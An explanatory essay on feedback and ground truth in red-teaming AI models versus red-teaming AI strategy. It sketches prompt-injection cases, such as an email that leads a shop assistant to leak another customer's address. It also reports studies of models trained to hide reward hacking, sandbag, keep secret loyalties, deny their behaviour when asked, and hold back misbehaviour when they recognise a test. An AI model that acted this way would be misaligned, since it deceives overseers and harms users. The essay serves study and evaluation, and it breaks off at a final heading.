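# Feedback and ground truth in red-teaming AI models and red-teaming AI strategy

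## Red-teaming a model and red-teaming a plan

Red-teaming means attacking a system or a plan to find its weaknesses, on behalf of the public or the people responsible for it. In AI, the term covers two activities. Model red-teaming means trying to make an AI model, or an application that runs on one, behave in ways it should not. For example, a tester might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a poison. Strategy red-teaming means looking for ways a plan of action, such as a bill or a proposed treaty, would fail. It produces a strategy critique, which is a written set of objections to the plan.

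The two practices differ most in how soon the red-teamer learns whether an attack worked. Someone testing a chatbot usually learns within minutes whether it gave the instructions they were trying to elicit. A critic who objects that a treaty would collapse may wait decades to find out, or never find out. But the difference is one of degree. Some attacks on models need hundreds of samples and a human adjudicator to confirm that they succeeded, and a reader can check some claims in a strategy critique in an afternoon.

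The name goes back to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team challenged a project's assumptions before anyone approved it, and that AI companies have since narrowed it to testing finished models. But the history they describe suggests that both practices are old, since the war-gamers tested plans and the security teams broke into real systems.

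Majumdar and colleagues also describe work that lies between red-teaming a model and red-teaming a plan. They want red teams at every stage of an AI system's life, starting with its inception, when the team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might use the finished system for other purposes. Prompting a model can't answer these questions, but a company may well have answers a year or two after launch.

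### Ground truth and the feedback loop

Ground truth is the fact against which someone can check a judgement. For a forecast of rain tomorrow, it is whether it rains, which will be known tomorrow. A feedback loop is a cycle in which an attempt is judged and the judgement changes the next attempt. Either can exist without the other. A teacher's mark on an essay can change how a pupil writes the next one, though no fact determines whether the mark is correct. The truth about a forecast may become known only after the forecaster has retired, too late to change their later forecasts.

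Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming gets its value from the feedback loop. They say an organisation should track what its red team finds, rank the findings by risk, repair what it can and verify that the repairs cause no new problems; otherwise the work is "merely a performative exercise". But an organisation can do all of this while acting on objections that are wrong. Whether the loop improves anything depends on how closely its verdicts match the ground truth.

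### One round against a model

Suppose a shop runs an assistant on a language model. The assistant reads customers' emails and can look up orders, and the shop forbids it to reveal one customer's address to another. An attacker sends an email that looks like a complaint but contains an instruction to look up someone else's order and copy the delivery address into the reply. After the model replies, a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the attack succeeded. The decision is easy here, because the shop has the whole exchange on file and the judge only has to check whether the address appears in the reply.

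If the address does appear, the developer may retrain the model on examples of such emails, rewrite its standing instructions or put a filter between the model and the customer. Then the attacker sends the same email again. A language model can respond differently to the same text each time, so a careful tester sends it many times and counts how often the address appears. The developer also has to make sure the assistant still tells customers their own addresses.

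Contests run this cycle very quickly. Gray Swan (2025), a company that stages public red-teaming competitions, published the results of one it held with the UK government's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked 22 language models working as agents, meaning that the models could take actions as well as produce text, and tried to elicit 44 specified kinds of harmful behaviour. They made 1.8 million attempts, about 60,000 a day, of which 62,000 succeeded, about 2,000 a day. The attack success rate (the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful) was about 3.4%.

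Under the rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, a panel of AI judges ruled on each attack immediately so that the attacker could refine it, and entrants who thought the panel was wrong could appeal to human experts. The company also offered prizes for catching an agent refusing a harmless request, which guards against developers stopping attacks by making the model useless.

The developer's feedback loop is slower than the attacker's because retraining a model takes longer than writing a new prompt, and sometimes nobody fixes a known flaw. In May 2026, testers tried an already public jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its creator had aimed it at an earlier DeepSeek model, but it worked on the successor without changes. Anyone could have known the result beforehand, but the flaw had not been fixed.

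The verdict is not always as clear as an address in an email. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* is a winner's account of a contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, where human adjudicators assessed the submissions. On the second day, the organisers changed what counted as success. They added a harder tier, for which an entrant had to find a substantial flaw and collect hundreds of samples to show that the model's tendency to misbehave was statistically significant. They also began to require English, because the adjudicators had trouble grading samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. At first the winner did not quite understand how the organisers distinguished a "flaw" from a "vulnerability". Even so, the adjudicators gave advice on an early submission in time for the winner to improve it and collect a bounty at the same event.

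### One round against a plan

The organisation ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, AI vastly more powerful than human beings. Its treaty proposal, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Phase 0, called Safety, is a set of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately. If countries execute them correctly, they should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states, and Phase 2 is about later building safe and transformative AI. Phase 0 would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can escape the environment they run in. It would also require models to be bounded and predictable, and developers to hold a licence for any model above a certain size.

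ControlAI wrote in *A Narrow Path* that nobody has a full solution and that "we need to iterate on better answers". In June 2025 it and Apart Research, which runs short research contests called sprints, invited the public to attack the plan.

One entrant asked how Phase 0 would fare in China, and later published the resulting critique. The critic attacked four assumptions.

ControlAI wants every country to have an AI regulator that is adequately independent from politics and has the power to shut down training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. The critic doubts that China could have such a regulator, because regulators there come under combined pressure from central government, local government and business. As examples, the critic cites attempts at independent regulation of the power sector in the early 2000s and the 2020 share offering of the financial firm Ant Group. In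 the failure the critic imagines, China signs and its regulator starts out in good faith, but then lets one training run go under-reported. Further small concessions follow until a leading laboratory is on its way to superintelligence and the regulator is either unaware or complicit.

Much of the daily enforcement would also fall to local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment. The critic can point to China's air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, during which local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Local officials would probably protect a laboratory that had become the pride of their region in the same way.

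The licensing rule relies largely on compute, the computing power used to train a model. A laboratory could evade the rule by training several pieces of a model on grey-market chips, each piece below the threshold, then passing a basic audit and merging the pieces afterwards. The critic adds that Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were catching up with much larger Western ones on far less training compute. The critic also argues that developers can improve a model's performance by using more compute when people run it, which a limit on training does not capture.

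China's interest in the treaty may also change. It has reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, but that reason weakens once it can make its own. The critic notes that North Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until it could develop weapons, and that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when missile defence became a higher priority. ControlAI does not discuss the risk of defection until Phase 1, when the treaty system is already in place.

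The critic thinks most of this can be fixed. The treaty could require competence and outside verification instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear sector, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies within Party-led ministries. It could also include sanctions and rewards from the start. The critic calls the conclusion that no treaty with China is possible "likely wrong" and suggests that the United States and the leading laboratories may currently be the bigger obstacle.

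The critic has looked for a weak point and pushed on it, as an attacker does with a model, but has no response to learn from. All four objections concern what would happen after China signed a treaty, and no treaty existed. Following the news every day that summer would not have shown whether they were right. At the 2025 World AI Conference, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. That is some evidence that Beijing wants a part in governing AI, but no evidence on whether a Chinese regulator could stand up to a favoured laboratory, a question the critic listed for later work. Another strong model trained on little compute would have supported one premise of the licensing objection, but it would not have been a case of evasion, because nobody had adopted the rule. If China had flatly refused to sign, the plan would have failed before any of the four objections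 could be tested.

Even a treaty signed on the day of the sprint could not have succeeded before June 2045 by ControlAI's own standard of 20 years, though it could have failed earlier. Three of the four failures also involve concealment, by a regulator that under-reports, local officials who manage the inspections, or a laboratory that passes its audit. For some time, an outside observer would see the same thing whether the critic was right or wrong.

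A year after the sprint, the plan was still a proposal. In June 2026, ControlAI's founder and chief executive again made the case for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Other plans in this field have time horizons nearly as long. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

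The entrants did receive other people's opinions. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* includes a copy of the page for another entry, in which Gideon Daniel Giftson T went through all six policies of Phase 0. He objected that the definitions were vague, that states had too little incentive to join, that the licensing scheme was inequitable and that nobody had planned for rare, extreme events. He also conceded that his own recommendations would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The reviewer's one-sentence comment begins "Thoughtful analysis" and picks out two of the issues, including the lack of incentives to join. From this, the entrant could learn that a knowledgeable reader found his objections sensible. The China critic had also thought incentives were a weak point, so at least two entrants and a reviewer agreed about that, but all three could still be mistaken.

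Apart Research has tried to make opinions of this kind fairer. At a different sprint, on AI safety start-ups, 101 people signed up and teams submitted 11 final entries. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* reports that the organisers chose the winners with a statistical model that allowed for reviewer bias. This can keep a harsh reviewer from ruining a good entry's chances. It cannot correct a wrong belief that all the reviewers share, because the data include no outcomes to compare with their scores.

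No one can rerun the attack on a plan, either, the way the shop's tester resends the email. If ControlAI rewrote Phase 0 without independent regulators, the critic could confirm that the old objection no longer applied. But neither ControlAI nor the critic would know whether the original weakness had been real, or whether the new arrangement would work any better in Beijing or Hebei.

Three questions follow. How can anyone score a critique of a strategy before the plan's outcome is known, and how much trust do those scores deserve? How can a planner tell a decisive objection, which if true should make them choose another plan or materially change this one, from an easy objection, which takes little effort to make and would leave the choice of plan unchanged even if true? How should funders divide money and effort between red-teaming models and red-teaming plans if attacks on models can be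 judged quickly, but attacks on plans only slowly or never?

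## How an attack on a model is judged to have succeeded

Developers and researchers usually summarize a round of model red-teaming as an attack success rate. That rate depends on how reliable the judge is and on several choices the testers made before calculating it.

### From a goal to a rate

In the example of the shop's assistant, the tester sets a goal, such as getting a particular customer's address, and collects the judge's verdict on each attack. The tester then combines the verdicts into one number, a step that researchers call aggregation.

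Researchers use "attack success rate" for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of goals achieved at least once. Suppose a tester tries each of 20 goals 50 times, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 3%. If those 30 successes cover 12 of the 20 goals, the rate per goal is 60%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that can't support the conclusions they draw. They give the example of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate survival among future patients. Similarly, an attack success rate describes one batch of attacks, while a developer wants to know how likely attacks of that kind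 are to succeed against the system. To define that probability, testers have to state what counts as success, which goals they care about, and what the attackers know and can do.

Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the probabilities the rates are meant to estimate are worth comparing. For example, two-year survival on one medical treatment is not worth comparing with three-year survival on another. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures the probability the testers want to know.

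### The criterion and the judge

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the ideal criterion for success, which they call an oracle. For the shop, the ideal criterion is whether the assistant told one customer where another lives. Its judge might be a rule that searches the reply for the other customer's address. That rule would miss a reply that gives directions to the house. It would also wrongly count a success if two customers shared a home and the assistant told one of them their own address. The shop wants to know how often attacks meet the ideal criterion, but it can only count how often the rule finds a match.

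Even a fairly good judge can distort the rate badly. Suppose 5% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but also counts 10% of the failures as successes. For 1,000 attacks, the verdicts look like this:

| | Judge counts a success | Judge counts a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack truly succeeded | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Attack truly failed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

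The tester would report a rate of 14%, nearly three times the true one, although the judge gave the right verdict on 900 of the 1,000 attacks. The false alarms outnumber the real successes because the judge sees far more failures than successes. In general, if *p* is the true rate, *t* the share of successes the judge catches and *f* the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the expected reported rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Here that is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14.

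By the same formula, a judge's errors can hide progress. If the developer halved the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate would only fall from 14% to 12%. A tester who knows *t* and *f* can calculate the true rate from the reported one: (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. But someone has to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand to estimate *t* and *f*.

The judge may also make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On one system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the expected reported success rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so the expected reported rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only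 because the judge is more likely to count its responses as harmful.

Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) scored the same attack with two judges. With a rule-based judge, it succeeded 24% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% against its Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so Haiku, not Sonnet, appeared more vulnerable.

Validity also depends on the requests being tested. Chu and colleagues (2024) compiled 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. Between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and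 two were clearly acceptable. Answering harmless requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe, even if the judge is accurate.

### One try or a hundred

Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Testers could therefore report a success rate of either 1% or 63% for the same attack on the same model, depending on whether they score each try or each set of 100 tries.

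Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported that their method succeeded on 89% of goals against one version of the open model Llama 2, while a rival method succeeded on 31%. Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses per goal for their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, but they collected only one response per goal for the rival method. With 392 tries, even an attack with a 1% chance of success on each try works at least once about 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

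To find out what had produced the high rate, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, asking for 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings of the model. About 20% of responses succeeded under almost every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply under settings that made the model's output more varied.

If attacks always succeed on two goals out of ten and never on the other eight, the average success rate is 20%, and after 49 tries at each goal the attacker still achieves only those two. If every try at any of the ten goals has a 20% chance of success, the average is also 20%, but after 49 tries at each goal the attacker will almost certainly have achieved all ten.

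Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating a plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods, giving each about 50 tries per goal. The best method achieved 88% of goals against a small Llama 2 model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each plain request 50 times, with no attack, and achieved 83%. They used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but many of the published methods may be worse than asking repeatedly.

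Either way of counting can be right, depending on what the shop wants to know. If it fears a thief who can send thousands of emails and needs only one address, it should measure how often at least one try succeeds. If it wants to know how many addresses will leak when a thousand people each try once, it should measure the success rate per try.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose no attack on a model works, but the judge wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successes. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 tries is over 99.99%. A tester who tries each goal up to 100 times, stopping when the judge reports a success, would report that attackers had achieved nearly every goal.

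*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and other institutions, measured how common such false alarms are. The researchers attacked four open models with several methods, ran an automatic judge over the responses, and collected human ratings for 6,642 responses the judge had flagged as harmful. The human raters considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts and its description of the ratings both point to 22%.) The researchers then tested four other automatic judges on a sample in which half the responses were harmful. On average, these judges did only slightly better than random guessing.

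Combining the judges didn't solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but still disagreed with the human raters. In one comparison, the method that relied most on repeated tries had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The sample probably makes the judges look worse than they are overall. It contains only responses that one judge had already flagged, so it leaves out plain refusals that any judge would recognise, and its harmless responses are unusually confusing. But these confusing responses are the ones that inflate an attack success rate. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal before concluding that an attack has worked.

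### The AISI and Gray Swan competition as a measurement

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) analyses the competition that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in spring 2025. The organisers chose how to judge each of the 44 scenarios according to its goal. If the goal was a forbidden action, such as overwriting another user's record in a database, a program checked whether the agent had taken it. If the goal was to elicit a certain kind of text, three language models read the whole conversation and the success criteria, then decided by majority vote. Some scenarios used both methods. Entrants could appeal rejected attacks to a stronger model a limited number of times per day, and if an appeal failed, they could ask for a person to review the attack. AISI did all of these human reviews and also helped to calibrate the automatic judges.

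This procedure corrects only wrongful rejections, because entrants have no reason to object when their attacks are wrongly accepted. When Zou and colleagues later read some of the accepted attacks, they found several that shouldn't have passed. In one scenario, the agent's instructions forbade it to write in French, and an entrant got it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times, which met the minimum length for French text. In another, an attack counted only if the agent knowingly overcharged for insulin, but some entrants had misled it into believing the price was justified.

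Zou and colleagues blame some of these mistakes on weak judges and others on success criteria that hadn't anticipated what entrants would try. They published examples of the mistakes but didn't estimate how many there were. The true number of successes is probably somewhat lower than reported. When they turned the best attacks into a benchmark, they used a stricter judge that was told to give the lower score when unsure.

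Gray Swan ranked the models by successes divided by conversations. The rates ranged from 1.47% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a version that reasons before answering, to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison is fairer than many, because all the models faced the same scenarios and judges, and the entrants didn't know which model they were attacking. But the entrants chose where to spend their effort, and the amount varied between models. OpenAI's o3 joined late and had 13,958 conversations, compared with 110,089 for the most robust model. Zou and colleagues warn that the late start may have inflated o3's rate.

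The same competition's success rate varies widely with how attacks are counted. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues calculated an average of 12.7% across their categories of harm, presumably with a different denominator. The rate was 27.1% for attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as a web page, and 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation. The rate was 100% if one counts goals, because the attackers made every model misbehave in every way they were asked to elicit. When Zou and colleagues replayed the selected attacks, a single try succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten tries succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models.

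Gray Swan ran another, narrower competition on attacks hidden in the data an agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648, so the overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

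The fall from 3.4% to 3.2% of attempts doesn't show progress, because the two competitions used different models and scenarios, and most attacks in the later one also had to make the agent's final answer hide from the user what it had done. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this kind of incoherent comparison. Repeating the competition doesn't solve the problem, because the organisers intend to use new scenarios and the latest models each time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

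### Why one success proves more than a thousand failures

If someone gets the shop's assistant to reveal an address and a person confirms it, the transcript is proof that the assistant has a weakness, even if every later attack fails. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red-teaming, in which the tester wants an example of bad behaviour and doesn't need to know how often it occurs.

A verdict from an automatic judge is weaker evidence. In the worked example above, only 45 of the 140 attacks that the judge counted as successes were real, so any one of them is probably a false alarm. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five such attacks is real is about 86%. A person can settle whether an attack succeeded by reading it.

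Failed attacks can only make a weakness look less likely. Suppose 300 attacks on the assistant all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so the tester can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* attacks that all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. At a 1% success rate, someone who sent the assistant ten thousand emails would get about a hundred addresses.

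Even this limit only covers attacks like the ones the tester tried, so a new kind of attack might succeed the first time. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concluded from a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 that red-teaming can prove a vulnerability exists but can't guarantee that none does. They described its results as a snapshot, which may no longer hold when the developer changes the model or its safeguards or when different people do the testing.

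In the later Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end. This suggests that attackers were not running out of weaknesses, since successes would then have become rarer.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reports growing evidence that capable models can recognise a red-teaming session as a test and hold back their misbehaviour, which is another reason to distrust failed attacks as evidence of safety. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, a million failed attacks may show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

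### Where a transcript can't settle the question

In the cases so far, a careful tester could tell from the response whether the attack had succeeded, but the response isn't enough to judge this for some of the dangers that worry governments most.

Uplift is the help a model gives someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a computer network, beyond what they could manage without it. A transcript can't show whether the person could have used the model's answer. The human raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked a response as harmful if the model had complied with the request, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. That is a reasonable measure of whether the model refuses, but not of whether it is dangerous.

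CSET points out that uplift in a cyberattack depends partly on the attacker's existing skill, how they use the model and the network they target. Testing the model alone leaves out the network. To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, on a task close to the real one. For weapons, the test has to stop well short of the real task, so estimating uplift still requires judgement.

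Harm in real use is also hard to infer from a test. In the second Gray Swan competition, attackers could read the conversation they were inserting their attack into and knew exactly which action they wanted the agent to take. Real attackers would usually have to find these out first. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, and say the results don't show how often attacks happen in the world.

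Testing a model alone can miss dangers. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service, where failures may come from the connection. It suggests that developers release models to small groups first, as software companies do, to learn how people use them.

Hidden aims are harder still to test for, because the tester doesn't know what to look for and so has no criterion to give a judge. A model might behave well in every conversation except those about one company or country, where it quietly serves someone else's interests. A model that passes every test may still have a hidden aim that the tests didn't cover.

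### Planting a hidden aim

Researchers can avoid this last problem by creating the ground truth themselves. They train a hidden aim into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the aim is, and see whether the auditors find it. An experimenter can also plant errors in a document or a plan and see whether reviewers find them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that popularised this approach, in which Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. That is encouraging, but it is one model and four teams, and a team that has learned the answer can't take part again. The method has also failed, as in a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025), where auditors who could only converse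 with the models couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticising AI regulation. At first many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The researchers also confirmed that the planting had worked by putting each model in 50 situations that should bring out its behaviour.

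The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. Another language model then judged whether any of the ten described the planted behaviour. This judge could still make mistakes, but unlike the judge of an ordinary audit, it could compare the guesses with the right answer. Allowing ten guesses makes the agent look more successful, just as allowing a hundred tries makes an attack look stronger.

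When the agent could only converse with the models, it found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations. The most useful tool, which sent the model a wide variety of prompts and collected the results, raised this to 58%. Some tools lowered the success rate. One, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the rate fell to 22.3%. The agent also misread good evidence. It had summaries of conversations in which one model grew steadily more enthusiastic, which was the planted behaviour, but it concluded that the model was flattering its users.

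The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder form of training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had received the stronger form, and hardly any tool helped with these models.

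*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to be secretly loyal to a particular party, with the loyalty affecting their behaviour only under a certain condition. The researchers audited the models with five techniques that used only the models' outputs. When the auditors didn't know whom the models served, they detected the loyalty in none of them, even if they knew the condition that activated it. They also found nothing in models without a secret loyalty, so the audit gave both groups the same clean result. An automated auditor did no better, and people who read its conversations confirmed that the loyal behaviour had never appeared in them. The researchers knew that the clean result was wrong because they had trained the loyalty into the models, but in an ordinary audit nobody would have known.

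Planted aims may still be a poor guide to aims that a model acquires by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their training changed the models narrowly, which may make the behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge gradually over the whole of training. Their main results also come from a single base model. Since nobody knows which kind of planting best reproduces accidental aims, they recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways, so that success on models that are easy to audit doesn't create false confidence.

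## Why a strategic plan rarely gives a clear verdict

In an audit of a model with a planted aim, the researchers know what the aim is before the auditors begin. Anyone who wants to grade a strategy critique has to wait for events, and often no event shows whether the critique was right.

### Delay and the single trial

In February 1997 George Kennan, the American diplomat who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote in the New York Times that expanding NATO towards Russia would be a fateful error. He expected it to inflame nationalist and anti-Western opinion in Russia and to harm Russian democracy. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 25 years after the article. Kennan had died in 2005, so he couldn't learn from either event. By 2022, wars in Kosovo, Iraq and Georgia and a long-serving Russian president had also given historians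 other explanations for Russia's hostility. Delay therefore also makes it harder to judge whether a strategist was right. Some forecasters get feedback sooner by dating their intermediate predictions, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027*, its scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

Most plans also run only once. Suppose a surgeon recommends a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients and gives the others relief from pain and a longer life. If the patient dies, the surgeon learns almost nothing about whether the advice was good, because about one patient in twelve dies even when the advice is good. After a thousand operations, the hospital knows fairly well whether the death rate is really 8%. The operation is an example from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which points out that people can properly use an outcome to revise their estimate of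 the odds only within a sequence of similar decisions.

A treaty on superintelligence would be a single case. Planners can compare it with past treaties, as the critic of Phase 0 did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But people who disagree about the plan will probably also disagree about which past treaties are similar enough to count.

### The course nobody took

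Even after a plan has ended, people see only what happened under it. To judge George Kennan's warning against NATO expansion, a historian would need to know what Russia would have done without it. His admirers point to the Russian hostility he predicted. His opponents reply that Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside the alliance, but no NATO member. Both sides accept these facts but disagree about what would have happened if NATO had never expanded.

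AI strategy has the same problem. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) claims that events have vindicated an objection he raised in 2013, when he asked two leaders of the movement that warns about AI risk why their campaign wouldn't inspire people to speed up the research they feared. By his account, both accepted that it might, and he thinks it did. DeepMind's first investor met the company's founder at an event run by an AI risk organisation, and Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference a few months before they helped found OpenAI.

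These links are good evidence that the campaign affected who founded the companies, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI would have developed without it. Google had commercial reasons to hire leading researchers in the field, and was already doing so by 2013, after a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin the year before. A loosely worded objection can also seem to come true in several different futures, and Landau-Taylor concedes that events differed from the warning. He and others had imagined safety researchers deliberately sprinting towards advanced AI in something like the Space Race.

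If nobody adopts a plan, its critics can't find out whether it would have worked. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, carry out inspections and impose penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan never took effect. Sceptics who had doubted that Moscow would accept were proved right within months, but nobody ever found out whether inspectors could have caught a secret bomb programme in the 1950s, or whether the Americans would have given up their weapons. Critics of *A Narrow Path* may end up in the same position if governments ignore the treaty it proposes.

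### Warnings that work and failures without witnesses

When a critic's warning persuades people to change a plan, they can't observe whether the original plan would have failed. In the 1990s, for example, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years repairing their software. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and some people concluded that the warning had been a false alarm. But one would expect few failures whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair. Sceptics noted that countries which had prepared much less also had few failures. This is some evidence for a false alarm, though many of those countries also depended less on old software.

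A plan can also look safe until it fails. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and they count those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 39% of the time. Casper and colleagues fear that governments will repeat this mistake with AI if they refuse to act on any danger that hasn't yet done observable harm.

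After the Challenger disaster, investigators could establish what had gone wrong and who had warned of it. If a strategy for superintelligence failed by killing everyone, nobody would be left to learn that its critics were right. Anyone looking back on a strategy against human extinction will find that extinction hasn't happened, whether the risk was tiny or enormous, so their survival is poor evidence that the strategy was sound. The problem is less severe for smaller catastrophes. A large nuclear war, for example, would probably leave survivors, and some of them might still have the documents needed to work out what went wrong.

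### How many verdicts it takes to grade a critic

Even a clear verdict on one plan is only weak evidence of a critic's skill. Suppose a critic predicted that a plan would fail, and it went ahead and clearly failed. Beforehand, an observer thought the critic was equally likely to be skilled, meaning right about 70% of plans, or guessing, and so right about half the time. The chance that the critic is skilled is now 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%. If the critic had been wrong, it would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%.

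To tell these critics apart reliably, the observer needs a test that a guesser passes at most 5% of the time and a skilled critic passes 80% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. Using the normal approximation, the number of independent verdicts required is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that match the 5% and 80% standards. Rounded up, that is 37 verdicts, and the critic passes by getting at least 24 of them right. A critic who received one clear verdict every two years would need 74 years.

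The verdicts must also be independent, so a critic can't reach 37 by making 37 objections to one treaty. If Chinese regulators gave in to a favoured laboratory, local officials would probably give in too, and two of the four objections to Phase 0 would succeed together. If a critic makes ten objections to one plan and the verdicts on any two have a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula for clustered data shows that the ten verdicts give only as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones.

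Guessing may also be too weak a baseline. If 70% of ambitious plans fail, someone who condemns every plan will be right 70% of the time without reading any of them. By the same method, it would take about 119 verdicts to distinguish a critic who is right 80% of the time from someone who condemns everything.

### Judging with the outcome in hand

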